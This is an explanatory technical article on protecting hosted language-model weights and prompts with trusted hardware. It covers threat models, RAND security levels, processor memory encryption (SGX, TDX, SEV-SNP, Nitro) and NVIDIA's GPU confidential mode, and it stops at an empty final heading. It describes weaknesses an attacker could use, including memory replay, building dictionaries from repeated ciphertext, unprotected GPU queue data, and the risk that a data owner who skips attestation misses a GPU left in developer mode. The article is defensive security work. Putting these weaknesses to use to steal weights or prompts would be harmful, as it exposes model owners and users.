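# Protecting AI Model Weights and Prompts in Trusted Hardware: What to Encrypt, How, and at What Cost

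## Who can read a hosted model's weights and prompts

Most people who use a large language model run it on somebody else's computer. The model's weights are a very long list of numbers that the developer produced by training. During inference, a program combines the weights with the text the user typed (the prompt) to produce a reply. The biggest models need servers full of specialised chips called accelerators, so inference mostly happens in data centres, and the company running the data centre may be neither the developer nor the user. By default, whoever administers those machines can read everything in their memory, including the weights and prompts. Trusted hardware prevents this by running a program while keeping its memory closed to the machine's administrators.

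### Three parties

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, starts from three parties. The model owner is usually the organisation that trained the model, though a company that adapts somebody else's model to its own records may own the adapted version. The data owner sends inputs and receives outputs. The service provider supplies the computers, either as bare infrastructure on which the model owner builds a service or as a finished product such as Amazon Bedrock.

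The model owner wants the weights and architecture hidden from the data owner and the service provider, while the data owner wants the prompts and replies hidden from the other two. The service provider has no secret of its own in the computation, but would like to be unable to see anyone else's, because it can sell that protection to a hospital or a cautious AI lab.

The operator means the administrators, data-centre staff and host software that run the machines. Operator-side leakage occurs when the operator, or someone who has taken over its systems, can read weights, prompts or outputs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) counts cloud providers, cluster administrators and other customers on the same hardware among the possible attackers. RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra,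 and points out that someone who steals the weights avoids that expense and needs only the architecture and enough computing power for inference.

A developer with its own data centre is both model owner and operator, but its users still have prompts to hide from it. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner might also prevent its own staff from accessing the weights directly, beginning at the start of training.

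### Where a request is readable

Security engineers distinguish three states of data. Data at rest is in storage, data in transit is moving across a network, and data in use is in memory while a program works on it. Encryption at rest and in transit is routine. Data in use is harder to protect, and a request spends much of its path through an ordinary server in that state.

The weights are stored as an encrypted file on disk and sent to the server over an encrypted connection. A program on the server decrypts them into host memory, the main processor's ordinary memory. It then copies them over a link to the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), where they stay while the model is in service. Once decrypted, they remain plaintext in host memory, on the link and in HBM.

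The prompt leaves the user's device encrypted with TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. In one common arrangement, the provider decrypts it on arrival and forwards it to the inference service, so the provider has the plaintext before the model runs. The host then splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and sends them across the link. HBM holds the resulting activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes from the prompt, and the KV cache, which stores attention values for the tokens so far. Someone with access to that cache may be able to recover parts of the prompt. The reply returns along the same path.

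An administrator who controls the operating system can copy host memory directly. Reading an accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes a little more effort, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that debugging features such as memory dumps can give access to it. Large models run across several accelerators, which also exposes the connections between the chips.

### Why not compute on encrypted data?

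A neural network layer multiplies its inputs by its weights. With ordinary encryption, multiplying two encrypted values gives a result unrelated to the product of the originals, so the chip has to decrypt them first.

Homomorphic encryption is the exception because it allows computation on encrypted data. The user encrypts a prompt, the server processes it without decrypting it, and only the user can decrypt the result. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that the technique was not mature enough for AI inference, and Chrapek and colleagues put its overheads at up to 10,000 times.

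Encrypted inference has sped up a good deal since. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an encrypted 128-token prompt, about a hundred words, through all 32 layers of Meta's small Llama 3 model in 366.4 seconds on one NVIDIA H100 accelerator, compared with 1,651.9 seconds for an earlier method. In November, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for a prompt of that length on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

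That is still very slow. An unencrypted pass has to read the model's roughly 16 GB of 16-bit weights once, which takes at least about 5 milliseconds on an H100, whose memory delivers 3.35 TB a second. A real unencrypted run takes somewhat longer, but the encrypted pass is still thousands of times slower, probably close to ten thousand. This model has only a fiftieth of the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B.

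Speed is one problem, and protecting the weights is another. In the system that Fan and colleagues built, the server holds the weights in plaintext and the security analysis treats them as public, so the system protects a user from the operator but does not protect the model owner. Multiparty computation, a related approach in which several computers each hold a meaningless share of the data, can hide both the user's data and the weights, but it requires heavy communication during inference and typically assumes that the participants don't collude.

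The practical alternative is to decrypt the data where the operator can't read it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated space whose memory the host cannot read and whose software outsiders can verify. Code inside it runs ordinary arithmetic on plaintext, which is why Chrapek and colleagues measured throughput losses of 4–8% on an H100 rather than a slowdown by a factor of thousands. A TEE that holds a single program is called an enclave, and one that holds a whole virtual machine is called a confidential VM. Processors protect the memory largely by encrypting it.

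Isolation alone does not let an outsider tell a genuine TEE from a fake one. The hardware therefore signs an attestation, a statement of what hardware and software are running. The attestation identifies the software by its measurement, a cryptographic hash that changes if anyone alters the code. A model owner can compare this measurement with the one it expects and withhold the decryption key if they differ.

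The protection still depends on the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for it to hold. Chrapek and colleagues compared two Intel technologies whose bases differ in size. SGX protects a program plus a thin supporting layer, while TDX protects a virtual machine and so requires trust in a full operating system. They found TDX much easier to use. However, TDX also requires trust in more code, and a single bug in that code could expose everything.

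### An inventory of one model

Llama 3.1 405B is a good example for calculations because Meta published its configuration. Its 405 billion parameters take about 405 GB at 8 bits (one byte) each.

The KV cache takes a short calculation. For each token, every layer stores a key and a value for each of its key-value heads. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the family, gives 126 layers and 8 key-value heads. It also gives a model dimension of 16,384 and 128 attention heads, which makes 128 numbers per head, the figure that *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) lists too. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number:

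2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes per token

That is about half a megabyte per token, or 16.9 GB for a prompt of 32,768 tokens. (Using the 128 attention heads instead of the 8 key-value heads would wrongly give 270 GB. Meta shared keys and values between heads partly to shrink this cache.) Meta's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters per token on English, so the text of the same prompt takes only about 129 KB.

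| In memory | Size | How long it stays | Whose secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 8-bit | 405 GB | As long as the model is in service | Model owner |
| KV cache, 16-bit, 32,768 tokens | 16.9 GB | A request, or longer if the service caches prompts | Data owner |
| Activations between two layers, 16-bit, whole prompt at once | 1.1 GB | A moment | Data owner |
| Prompt text | 0.13 MB | A request, unless something logs it | Data owner |

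An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone need at least six H100s. A standard server with eight has 640 GB, enough for the weights and about thirteen caches of this size, if we ignore everything else the server must hold.

These sizes make protecting weights quite different from protecting prompts. The weights are one large secret that rarely changes and is the same for every user, so the owner can encrypt them once, before any request arrives. A thief also has to move a lot of data to profit. RAND relies on this in one of its proposals for researchers who need to run arbitrary code on the weights, a server that can send out no more than 400 KB an hour. RAND assumes that a thief would settle for a compressed 4-bit copy, which for Llama 3.1 405B is about 200 GB. At 400 KB an hour, copying it would take 58 years, while copying the 129 KB prompt would take twenty minutes.

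Limits on outgoing data are a real defence for weights but close to useless for prompts. RAND concedes that they could fail for weights too if much smaller models became dangerous. Prompts are also sensitive in fragments. Leaking one line with a name and a diagnosis may do all the harm, whereas RAND doubts that 1% of a model's weights would be of much use to anyone. Prompts also come from a stream of strangers, each of whom needs a fresh encrypted channel and some reason to trust the machine at the other end.

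The KV cache is hard to protect because it must be kept as secret as the prompt but is closer in size to the weights. Protecting the prompt text without the cache achieves very little. For 129 KB of text, the cache holds 17 GB of derived values, about 130,000 times as much, and the server writes new ones for each request.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore treat confidential data and confidential models as independent goals with separate designs. A system can achieve either goal without the other, so a buyer can't tell from the label "confidential inference" whether a product protects the data, the model, or both.

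### What the attacker controls

The threat model for confidential inference assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the host's operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), the network, and the storage holding the encrypted weights. The attacker may be an intruder, an insider, or one of the three parties themselves, since each treats the other two as adversaries.

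A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant only to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. Pattern Labs and Anthropic take this standard from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, which aims to make reading a TEE's contents "not an economically or logically viable attack". How much an attacker will spend depends on how valuable those contents are.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of the chipmaker's documentation, trusts the platform operator to keep the service available and launch it correctly, but not with unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory. The design should stop an administrator from reading a virtual machine's memory. It does not cover physical attacks or side channels (information that escapes through timing, access patterns, power use and the like). It also excludes several failures that involve no attack on the hardware: vulnerable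 inference code, an application that logs the prompts it receives, a malicious software image from the model provider, and a corrupt administrator at the service that releases the keys. The operator can also switch the machine off.

Data owners tend to give too little attention to the risk of a malicious software image, since the code inside the TEE reads every prompt. If the model owner wrote that code, attestation proves to users only that it is running, so they need to inspect it or rely on someone who has.

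### What SL4 and SL5 require

How much protection the weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND's report grades the security of AI developers on five levels. A system at Security Level 4 (SL4) can probably stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, including many intelligence agencies. SL5 is meant to stop the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities.

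At SL4, RAND calls for confidential computing when available, on three conditions. The TEE must withstand physical attack. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the TEE and never leave it. The TEE may run only signed code that auditors have checked in advance and that outputs only the model's response. NVIDIA excludes physical attack from what its confidential computing protects against, so it does not meet the first condition. RAND reached the same conclusion in 2024 about the confidential computing then available on GPUs.

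SL5 is much stricter, and RAND gives two options for storing weights at this level. The first is a completely isolated network from which no more than 50 GB may leave in a month. The second, which RAND expects all production services to use, is modeled on the hardware security module, the tamper-resistant box in which certificate authorities keep their most valuable keys. The machine learning version would hold the weights, offer inference and limited fine-tuning, and have no way to output the weights. Circuitry, and not just signed software, would enforce these limits. RAND knew of no such device. The engineering gap is large because a certificate authority's signing key is a few hundred bytes, while Llama 3.1 405B has to read about 405 GB of weights for each token it generates.

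The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about these upper levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder one of the most capable states. They overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step for protecting weights, though RAND did not consider it ready for production in mid-2024.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since turned the top level into a draft specification, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, for defending against an adversary with the equivalent of a thousand experts and up to $1 billion. Under the draft, the accelerator should block the host from accessing its memory without relying on host software, encrypt what it sends to other accelerators, verify the code it runs, and resist tampering wherever data is in plaintext, including in the compute cores. Current chips do not meet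 these requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, memory isolation and code verification still depend on a TEE in the main processor. The draft targets 2028 or 2029, and because such features take years to develop, Thiergart and colleagues urge AI companies to approach chipmakers while the designs can still be changed.

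## How processors encrypt and isolate chosen memory

Weights and prompts usually pass through a server's main processor on their way to an accelerator, so the processor's memory is the first thing to protect. The processor works on data in its caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip. Most data sits in DRAM, the separate chips that make up the server's main memory. It travels between DRAM and the processor over wires that someone with access to the machine could tap. Designers of trusted hardware generally assume that only the inside of the processor is safe.

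### One write and one read

Suppose a program inside a TEE stores part of a prompt. The processor translates the program's address into a physical location and checks that the program may use it. The data then goes into a cache, still in plaintext. When the processor needs the space for other data, it evicts the cache line, the 64-byte block that holds the prompt data. The line passes through an encryption engine in the memory controller, the part of the processor that handles DRAM traffic, so only ciphertext travels over the wires to DRAM.

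When the program reads the data again, the processor rechecks the program's permission. If the line has left the cache, the memory controller fetches the ciphertext and the engine decrypts it. Some engines also check that nobody has altered the line since the processor wrote it. The plaintext goes back into the cache, and the program continues normally after a small delay.

In a server with two processors, the link between them is also exposed. *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) describes how Intel's servers encrypt protected cache lines before they cross this link and check them for tampering on arrival.

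### Who may ask, and what a probe would see

Encryption keeps a probe on the memory wires from reading plaintext. It does much less against other software on the same processor, because the caches hold plaintext and the encryption engine decrypts whatever it fetches with the right key. Processors stop that software with access control, the hardware rules about which program may use which memory.

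Intel's SGX, which protects individual programs in enclaves, handles encryption and isolation separately. All enclaves on a machine share one encryption key, so encryption does not isolate them from each other. Johnson and colleagues explain that access checks inside the processor do, and that these checks work the same way whatever encryption Intel uses for the DRAM.

Some processor features encrypt memory without the access control. Intel's Total Memory Encryption (TME) encrypts all of a server's memory with one key that software can't read. AMD's Secure Memory Encryption (SME) lets the operating system choose which pages to encrypt. A page is the unit, typically 4 KB, in which processors manage memory. According to WikiChip, SME uses a single key, and the processor generates a new one at each boot.

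Both schemes help if someone steals the memory modules, but they don't stop an administrator who controls the operating system, because the engine decrypts the data for any software that the operating system allows to read it. A provider that advertises "encrypted memory" may therefore offer a model owner no protection from the provider's own host software.

### Counters, codes and a tree

The strongest memory encryption that Intel has shipped came with the first version of SGX. Gueron (2016), in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*, sets out the design. The engine splits each 64-byte line into four 16-byte pieces. For each piece it uses AES, the standard cipher, to turn the line's address, the piece's position and a counter into a pad of random-looking bits. It then combines the pad with the data by XOR, which flips each data bit wherever the pad has a 1:

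ciphertext = data XOR AES(key; address, position, counter)

In counter-mode encryption, the same pad encrypts and decrypts the data. The counter changes every time the processor writes the line, so a pad never repeats under the same key.

Data encrypted only in counter mode is easy to tamper with, because flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. The engine therefore stores a 56-bit authentication code with each line, computed from the ciphertext, address and counter using secret keys. If the code doesn't match on a read, the engine discards the data and locks the memory controller, and the machine has to restart with new keys. Each guess at a code has a one in 2<sup>56</sup> chance of being right. Gueron estimates that an attacker making one guess per millisecond would take about two million years on average to succeed.

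An attacker can still mount a replay attack by copying a memory line's ciphertext, authentication code and counter, waiting for the program to change the line, and then putting all three old values back. The old values match each other because the engine produced them together.

Replay threatens secrecy as well as correctness. In Gueron's example, the attacker loads a forged enclave and records its memory, then loads the genuine enclave and replaces its memory with the recording. The processor would keep reporting the genuine enclave's measurement while running the forged code. If a model owner had released a decryption key based on that measurement, the attacker's code could use the key.

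An attacker can't replay counters stored on the chip, but the chip doesn't have room for all of them. The original design protected 96 MB of data, or about 1.6 million lines, and their counters alone take about 11 MB. The engine therefore uses an integrity tree. It groups eight counters into one line and protects them with a code that depends on another counter, one level up. That counter is stored in a line with seven others, which depends on a counter above it, and so on. Each level is an eighth the size of the one below, going from 12 MB to 1.5 MB, 192 KB and 24 KB, until the top level fits into 4 KB of storage on the chip. To replay an old line, an attacker would also have to replay every level above it, including the top level, which they can't access because it is on the chip.

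Using the tree slows memory access. A single read can require six lines from DRAM, one for the data, one for its authentication code and four for the levels of counters. A small cache of recently used counters cuts this to two in the best case. Gueron measured an average slowdown of 5.5% for a Go-playing program on ten inputs, with a range of 2.2% to 14%. The test conditions were favourable, since the whole program fitted in protected memory and did almost no input or output.

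It also costs space. For each 64-byte line the engine stores a 56-bit counter and a 56-bit code:

56 + 56 = 112 bits = 14 bytes, and 14 / 64 = 21.9%

The real figure was slightly higher because the engine fits only eight of these 7-byte values into a 64-byte line. As a result, 96 MB of data needed 24 MB for counters and codes, or 25%, plus the upper levels of the tree. At 22%, the 405 GB of weights in Llama 3.1 405B would need another 89 GB. In *Efficient Memory Encryption for Neural Network Accelerators*, Stoian, Aimoniotis and colleagues propose reducing this by keeping a counter and code for each large block of weights instead of each line.

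Even with the counters, someone watching the memory can still see when the processor writes and to which addresses. Gueron explicitly left this problem out of the design.

### Encryption by address alone

This first version of SGX protected too little memory to hold a large language model. *SecScale* (2024), which proposes a more scalable design, notes that performance overheads limited enclaves to 128–256 MB and that Intel dropped this kind of SGX from its 11th- and 12th-generation processors.

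For servers, Intel considered enlarging the tree. Storing more counters on the chip increases the protected memory only in proportion, while an extra level multiplies it by eight but adds another memory access. Johnson and colleagues report that Intel decided to remove the tree altogether. Its server processors use a mode called AES-XTS, which needs no counters. The engine derives a value T from the physical address and mixes it in before and after encrypting:

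ciphertext = T XOR AES(key; data XOR T)

The processor has nothing extra to store or fetch, and Intel now supports up to 1 TB of enclave memory on its Xeon 6 processors. A small example, with 4-bit blocks and made-up cipher outputs, shows what Intel gave up. A program writes 0101 to an address and later writes the same value there again.

- In counter mode, the first write might use the pad 0110, which gives 0101 XOR 0110 = 0011. By the second write the counter has moved on and the pad is, say, 1011, which gives 0101 XOR 1011 = 1110. The two ciphertexts differ.
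- In address-based mode, let T be 1001 for this address. The engine computes 0101 XOR 1001 = 1100, the cipher turns 1100 into, say, 0001, and 0001 XOR 1001 = 1000. The second write has the same data, address and key, so the ciphertext is 1000 again.

T is different at another address, so the same data stored in two places produces different ciphertexts, and a single snapshot of the memory doesn't reveal the repeats. But someone who watches one location over time can tell when an old value returns, and can gradually build a dictionary of ciphertexts for that location.

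Intel (2026) acknowledges this in a technical paper on its memory protections and rates their confidentiality against physical attacks as only "partial". The protections work against an attacker who sees the ciphertext once, for example by removing the memory modules after a reset. Each 16-byte block has its own dictionary. Adding a random value to the data once only makes the dictionary bigger, so to hide repeats, software has to vary the data on every write, which takes up space. AMD (2022) also gives guidance on limiting the effects of visible ciphertext.

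This weakness probably matters more for prompts than for weights. A server typically writes the weights to memory once and then only reads them, so an attacker has few changes to observe. Buffers for prompts and replies hold new data for each request, often at the same addresses.

Removing the tree also removed a defence against software attacks. Server memory layouts are complicated, and a malicious host might map two addresses, one inside the protected region and one outside, to the same physical location, then write through the outside address to bypass the access checks. The tree would have detected the change. Intel instead uses one spare bit in each line's error-correction data to record whether protected software wrote the line. If an enclave reads a line that ordinary software wrote, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX. If ordinary software reads an enclave's line,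 it gets a fixed value. This check can't detect two overlapping addresses that are both inside the protected region, so trusted firmware looks for those at boot.

Some Intel processors can add a 28-bit authentication code (Intel's paper also gives 29 bits) to address-based encryption. The code is stored in the error-correction memory, so it uses no extra bandwidth but leaves less room for correcting errors. It doesn't prevent physical replay, because an attacker can restore an old memory line together with its old code, and the two will match.

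| Encryption mode | Security data per 64-byte line | Can a probe see repeated values? | Detects physical tampering | Detects physical replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SGX: counters, codes and tree | 14 bytes, plus the tree | No | Yes | Yes |
| Address-based (AES-XTS) | Ownership bit | Yes | No | No |
| Address-based with code | Ownership bit and 28-bit code | Yes | Partly | No |

Product descriptions can omit these differences. Intel describes the larger enclave memory as "integrity-protected" on its page about the 1 TB limit, but the comparison by Johnson and colleagues shows that, without the optional code, that memory's integrity is protected only against software attacks. A model owner worried that data-centre staff could probe the hardware needs to ask which mode a server runs.

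### Choosing what to protect

With SGX, the firmware reserves a range of memory at boot, and the developer decides what goes in it. That can be a small piece of a program or, with a supporting layer that handles calls to the operating system, a whole inference server.

AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect whole virtual machines, so applications need no changes. Each virtual machine has its own encryption key, and its operating system uses one bit of the address to mark each page as private or shared. Private pages hold secrets, and the machine uses shared pages to communicate with the outside. The hypervisor still decides how much memory each machine gets, and it is difficult to let it manage private pages without letting it read or change them.

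SEV-SNP does this with an ownership table. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* reports that each 4 KB page needs a 16-byte entry. The table therefore takes up about 0.4% of the memory it covers, far less than the 22% for counters and codes. The processor checks the table before any write and blocks the hypervisor from writing to a virtual machine's private pages.

The hypervisor could still swap one physical page for another, so that the virtual machine reads old data instead of new. AMD (2020) prevents this by requiring the virtual machine to accept each new page with an instruction that only it can run. If the hypervisor later assigns a different page, the new entry starts out as not accepted, and the virtual machine can't use the page as private memory. This stops replay by software without needing an integrity tree. It doesn't protect against someone who manipulates the memory wires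 while the machine is running, an attack AMD puts out of scope.

TDX puts a software module, signed by Intel, between the hypervisor and the virtual machine's private memory. The hypervisor calls the module to add or remove pages, and the module ensures that no page belongs to two virtual machines at once. The processor also keeps an ownership bit for each cache line. A hypervisor can overwrite a private line, but the processor detects the damage when the virtual machine next reads it, so the virtual machine should never use the altered data. AMD's table instead blocks the write.

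The two designs differ more on reads. In the design AMD published in 2020, the processor doesn't check the hypervisor's reads against the ownership table, because encryption already hides the plaintext. The hypervisor can therefore read the ciphertext. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so the hypervisor could watch for repeated values without physical access to the machine. Under TDX, such a read returns a fixed pattern, according to Intel's white paper, so an attacker would normally need physical access to collect ciphertext.

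| Design | What it protects | Who chooses the memory | What the host gets if it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX on servers | A program or part of one | The developer, within a range reserved at boot | A fixed value |
| SEV-SNP (2020 design) | A virtual machine | The virtual machine marks pages private or shared | Ciphertext |
| TDX | A virtual machine | The virtual machine marks pages private or shared | A fixed pattern |
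| SME | Marked pages | The host's operating system | Plaintext |
| TME | All memory | Nobody, once the firmware has turned it on | Plaintext |

Intel also sells a multi-key version of TME that can use a different key for each page. In its basic form, the hypervisor assigns the keys and can use any of them, so the encryption doesn't protect memory from the operator. TDX uses the same engine but reserves some keys for protected machines and the Intel module.

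### What has to stay in shared pages

A virtual machine with only private pages couldn't receive a prompt or send a reply. Network cards and disks normally can't read private memory, so data going to or from them has to pass through shared pages, as do requests to the hypervisor. An SGX enclave similarly has to exchange data with the outside through ordinary memory.

The host can read shared pages, so software has to encrypt whatever goes into them. When a model loads, the disk places the encrypted weight file in shared pages, and the virtual machine copies it into private pages and decrypts it there. A prompt arrives in the same way, as network packets encrypted with TLS. The virtual machine encrypts the reply before sending it out through shared pages. If the software decrypts a prompt while it is in a shared page, the host can read it, and the hardware does not prevent this.

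The host can also change shared data at any moment. Software should copy incoming data to private memory before checking it, so that the host cannot alter it between the check and the use. As a further safeguard, a processor with TDX does not run code from shared pages.

All this copying takes time. AMD has announced an extension that lets a virtual machine verify a device's attestation and then give the device direct access to private pages. The extension is meant for AI accelerators, among other devices.

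### Nitro keeps the operator out differently

SEV-SNP and TDX use the processor to keep out a hypervisor that is presumed hostile. The Nitro System from Amazon Web Services (AWS) instead relies on its hypervisor, which AWS designed so that its own staff can't use it to reach customers' data.

AWS's *Confidential computing* says that no person or system can log in to the host machines or read a customer's memory. Staff do maintenance through a short list of audited commands, none of which gives access to customer data. According to AWS, the hypervisor has no shell or network software, and it assigns each virtual machine its own processor cores and memory. Dedicated cards handle storage and networking. AWS encrypts the memory on all instances with recent processors as an additional defence against physical attacks.

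Customers have to trust AWS to have built Nitro as described, though they don't need to trust every administrator who works there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that limits on operator access can be hard for outsiders to verify. A third party has reviewed Nitro's limits, and AWS has written them into its service terms.

AWS has recently added stronger evidence, a mathematical proof. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component of the hypervisor that controls all access to virtual machines' memory. AWS has proved that this component prevents anyone from reading or changing a virtual machine's private data without authorisation. The proof covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and it assumes that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. Saidi calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. This slightly overstates the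 result, because the proof covers only one component, although that component matters most for isolation. The engine is available only on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processors.

Nitro Enclaves protect data from the customer's own administrators, which would suit a developer that wants to keep weights away from its own staff. A customer can split off part of a virtual machine as an enclave with its own memory and cores, no network connection and no permanent storage. The enclave has the same protection against AWS as the original virtual machine. Customers who don't want to rely on the AWS hypervisor for secrecy can choose instances with SEV-SNP, where each virtual machine has its own memory encryption key.

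## Extending protection from the processor to the accelerator

A confidential VM protects weights and prompts while they are in the main processor's memory. But a large model has to run on an accelerator, which is a separate device with its own memory. The processor blocks the accelerator from the VM's private pages, as it would a network card. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the security of NVIDIA's H100, a GPU (the most common kind of AI accelerator), and explains that a host administrator can ordinarily read and change both the registers that configure the chip and the contents of its memory.

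### Where to decrypt the weights

Some designs connect a TEE in the processor to an ordinary accelerator, an approach that could work with accelerators data centres already own. Because the accelerator can't prove its identity or block the host's access, something else has to guard the connection. HIX, a research design from 2019, changed the interconnect hardware to do this. Gu and colleagues note that it doesn't stop physical attacks on the GPU's memory or on PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its accelerators. Other researchers have tried to avoid new hardware. SAGE (2023) uses a program in an SGX enclave to verify the GPU, and Honeycomb (2023) analyses GPU programs as they load to check that they are safe.

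The alternative is to give the accelerator its own TEE, which can attest to its state and decrypt what it receives. Graviton proposed this for GPUs in 2018, but its designers could only test it in emulation because they couldn't modify NVIDIA's chips. A model owner using such an accelerator still has to decide where to send the key that decrypts the weights.

In a two-TEE design, such as NVIDIA's confidential mode, the processor receives the key to the weight file. The confidential VM decrypts the file in private memory, re-encrypts it with a key it shares with the accelerator, and sends it across the link for the accelerator to decrypt. In a one-TEE design, the key to the weight file goes straight to the accelerator, and the host passes along the encrypted file, which it can't decrypt.

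The two-TEE design requires more trust because the weights exist as plaintext in two places, and a flaw in either TEE can expose them. The confidential VM also has full authority to configure the GPU, so Gu and colleagues conclude that an attacker who breaks into the VM has effectively defeated the GPU's protection too.

### Starting NVIDIA's confidential mode

NVIDIA's design grew out of a feature for preventing film piracy. Its GPUs already had a protected memory region for decoded video frames, and any unit that read from this region, except the one that drives the display, could not write anywhere else. NVIDIA adapted the feature for its Ampere GPUs, but the adapted version kept only data secret, not code, and couldn't prevent tampering with either. The H100, from the next generation, Hopper, was the first to have a full confidential mode.

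Much of that mode is proprietary, so Gu and colleagues reconstructed it from patents, open-source driver code and measurements on an H100. The operator turns the mode on with a setting stored on the GPU's board, which takes effect at the next reset. The GPU then boots in stages, starting with a small security processor that runs code fixed in the chip. Each stage checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware for the next. The driver passes some of this firmware through ordinary memory that the host can alter, but the GPU rejects any altered copy because its signature no longer matches.

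During startup, the GPU also sets up a firewall against the host. To test it, Gu and colleagues read the H100's entire 16 MB register space four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. Turning confidential mode on cut the share of reads that returned a nonzero value from 7.94% to 0.02%, and nearly all the other reads then returned zero. That still leaves 1,042 readable fields. NVIDIA doesn't document what they contain, and Gu and colleagues have asked it to.

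Next, the NVIDIA driver inside the confidential VM sets up encryption with the GPU. The two use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets them agree on a secret over a connection that others can read. From this secret they derive 44 session keys on an H100:

- 6 for the processor that manages the GPU
- 6 for SEC2, a security controller that checks and decrypts incoming data
- 32 for the eight copy engines, which move data in and out of GPU memory (one key per direction, for the operating system and for applications: 8 × 2 × 2)

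The GPU then signs an attestation report to prove that it is genuine, using a key derived from a secret fused into the chip at the factory. The driver accepts no work until the GPU is marked as ready. NVIDIA's attestation software does this after checking the report. Users can also do it by hand, according to the release notes for NVIDIA's confidential computing software (NVIDIA, 2025), so a careless model owner could skip the check.

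### Copying data through a staging buffer

The GPU can't read the VM's private pages, and the firewall stops the VM from writing directly to protected GPU memory, so the VM and GPU exchange data through a staging buffer, an area of shared memory that the host can also read. To load weights, the driver encrypts them in private memory and puts the ciphertext in the buffer. A copy engine on the GPU fetches it, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into protected memory. Results return the same way in reverse.

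The cipher is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that every message also uses a counter value, which hides repeated data as the counters in the first version of SGX do. The counter also stops replay. If an attacker records message 7 and sends it again later, the receiver's own count has moved on to 8, so the authentication tag doesn't match and decryption fails.

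Outsiders have only partial evidence that weights and prompts travel this way. Gu and colleagues traced six kinds of traffic between the VM and the GPU, but they couldn't see inside the most important kind, the traffic of CUDA, because its main components are closed-source. CUDA is the NVIDIA software that AI programs use to run on GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 GiB from a B200, a GPU of the newer Blackwell generation, while monitoring the VM's encryption library. The library made 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 GiB, so the bulk data did arrive encrypted. But they were measuring performance, not auditing security, and the test doesn't cover smaller items such as the settings passed to each GPU program.

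Keys also have to be replaced after heavy use, because a counter value must never repeat under the same key and a heavily used key gives an attacker more ciphertext to work with. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's software replaces keys automatically. The release notes from the same month, August 2025, list Blackwell GPUs and Hopper's multi-GPU mode as exceptions. In the multi-GPU mode, users had to restart the VM to get new keys, and an application would crash if its counter ran out.

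### Commands and what they reveal

The VM also sends the GPU a constant stream of commands that specify, for example, which program to run and where its data is. If the host could change these, it might make the GPU compute something else. NVIDIA therefore encrypts or signs the commands, and SEC2 verifies the signed ones before the GPU acts on them.

This protection has gaps. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of each command sent to the GPU's management processor but leaves the queue information in plaintext. The host can see when commands arrive and could reorder, repeat or drop them by altering the queue information. Large transfers on a related channel also take measurably longer than small ones, so an observer could guess a transfer's size from its duration.

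Gu and colleagues found no plaintext weights or prompts, but the leaks they did find reveal GPU activity that could help an attacker infer what the GPU is computing. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. They had tested driver versions 550 and 570, and NVIDIA's drivers have since reached version 595, so some of the gaps may no longer exist.

### Inside the protected region

In confidential mode, the GPU divides its memory into a protected region and an unprotected one. Weights, activations and the KV cache belong in the protected region, where the GPU computes on them as plaintext at full speed. Once a compute unit has accessed the protected region, any attempt to access memory outside it causes a fault. The copy engines can move data in and out of the region, but they encrypt whatever they take out. The processor can't read the region over PCIe, and other GPUs can't read it over NVLink,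 NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs.

Confidential mode also restricts the legitimate tools that data centres use to inspect GPUs. Many servers have a small management computer that gives remote technicians access to almost everything in the machine. In confidential mode, the GPU sends this computer only data about the card's health. NVIDIA also disables the hardware debugging port and the performance counters, since an attacker could use detailed counts of a chip's activity to work out what it is processing.

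Developers need those counters to make their programs faster, so NVIDIA provides a separate developer mode that keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on. A dishonest operator might start a GPU in this mode. The attestation report shows which mode is active, and the standard check fails if the GPU is in developer mode. A model owner who skips attestation may never find out, because in this mode the GPU starts already marked as ready.

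When a program frees protected memory, the driver sends signed commands to SEC2 to erase it. A reset deletes all session keys and wipes the memory before the host or the next customer can reach it. Gu and colleagues found that the erase commands can be read but not forged, and that the GPU's "finished" signal is unprotected, so the host could tamper with it.

### From one GPU to a rack

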